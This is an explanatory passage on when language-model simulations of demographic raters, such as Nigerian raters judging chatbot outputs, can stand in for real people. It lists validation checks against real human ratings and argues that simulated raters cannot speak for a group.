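Even if its predictions are accurate, a language model simulating Nigerian raters has no stake in how a chatbot represents Nigerians and no standing to speak for them. A real rater has agreed to take part, and can object to the question or mention something the researcher hadn't thought of. Similarly, an accurate election forecast doesn't make voting unnecessary. This objection matters much more when a company wants to say that Nigerians approve of its product than in a pilot that nobody will cite as a group's opinion.

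### What to check against real raters

A judge that follows the majority can pass Omar and colleagues' test even if it represents a minority's ratings poorly. They therefore suggest running the test separately for each group, which takes at least three ratings per item from that group. About 100 items are often enough, so a study would need roughly 300 real ratings from every group it simulates. Simulation can save money on later pairs, but researchers still have to recruit raters from each group first.

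Before relying on simulated ratings, a study should check the following:

- Human agreement is at least 0.2. Below 0.1, even a model that answers at random can pass the test. The raw side-by-side ratings that Gienapp and colleagues collected, at 0.19, would just miss this threshold.
- The profile improves on the same model without one, for the group it names.
- The simulated answers are as varied as the real ones. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test that a model fails if it makes raters look too much alike.
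- The verdict stays the same when the two responses swap places, and the judge comes from a different model family from the systems it compares.
- The model also matches the group on pairs likely to divide people, such as a list with three Nigerians against one with three Indonesians.

Each new model, type of prompt or language needs a new check. The published result should report the number of human raters separately from any simulated ones.
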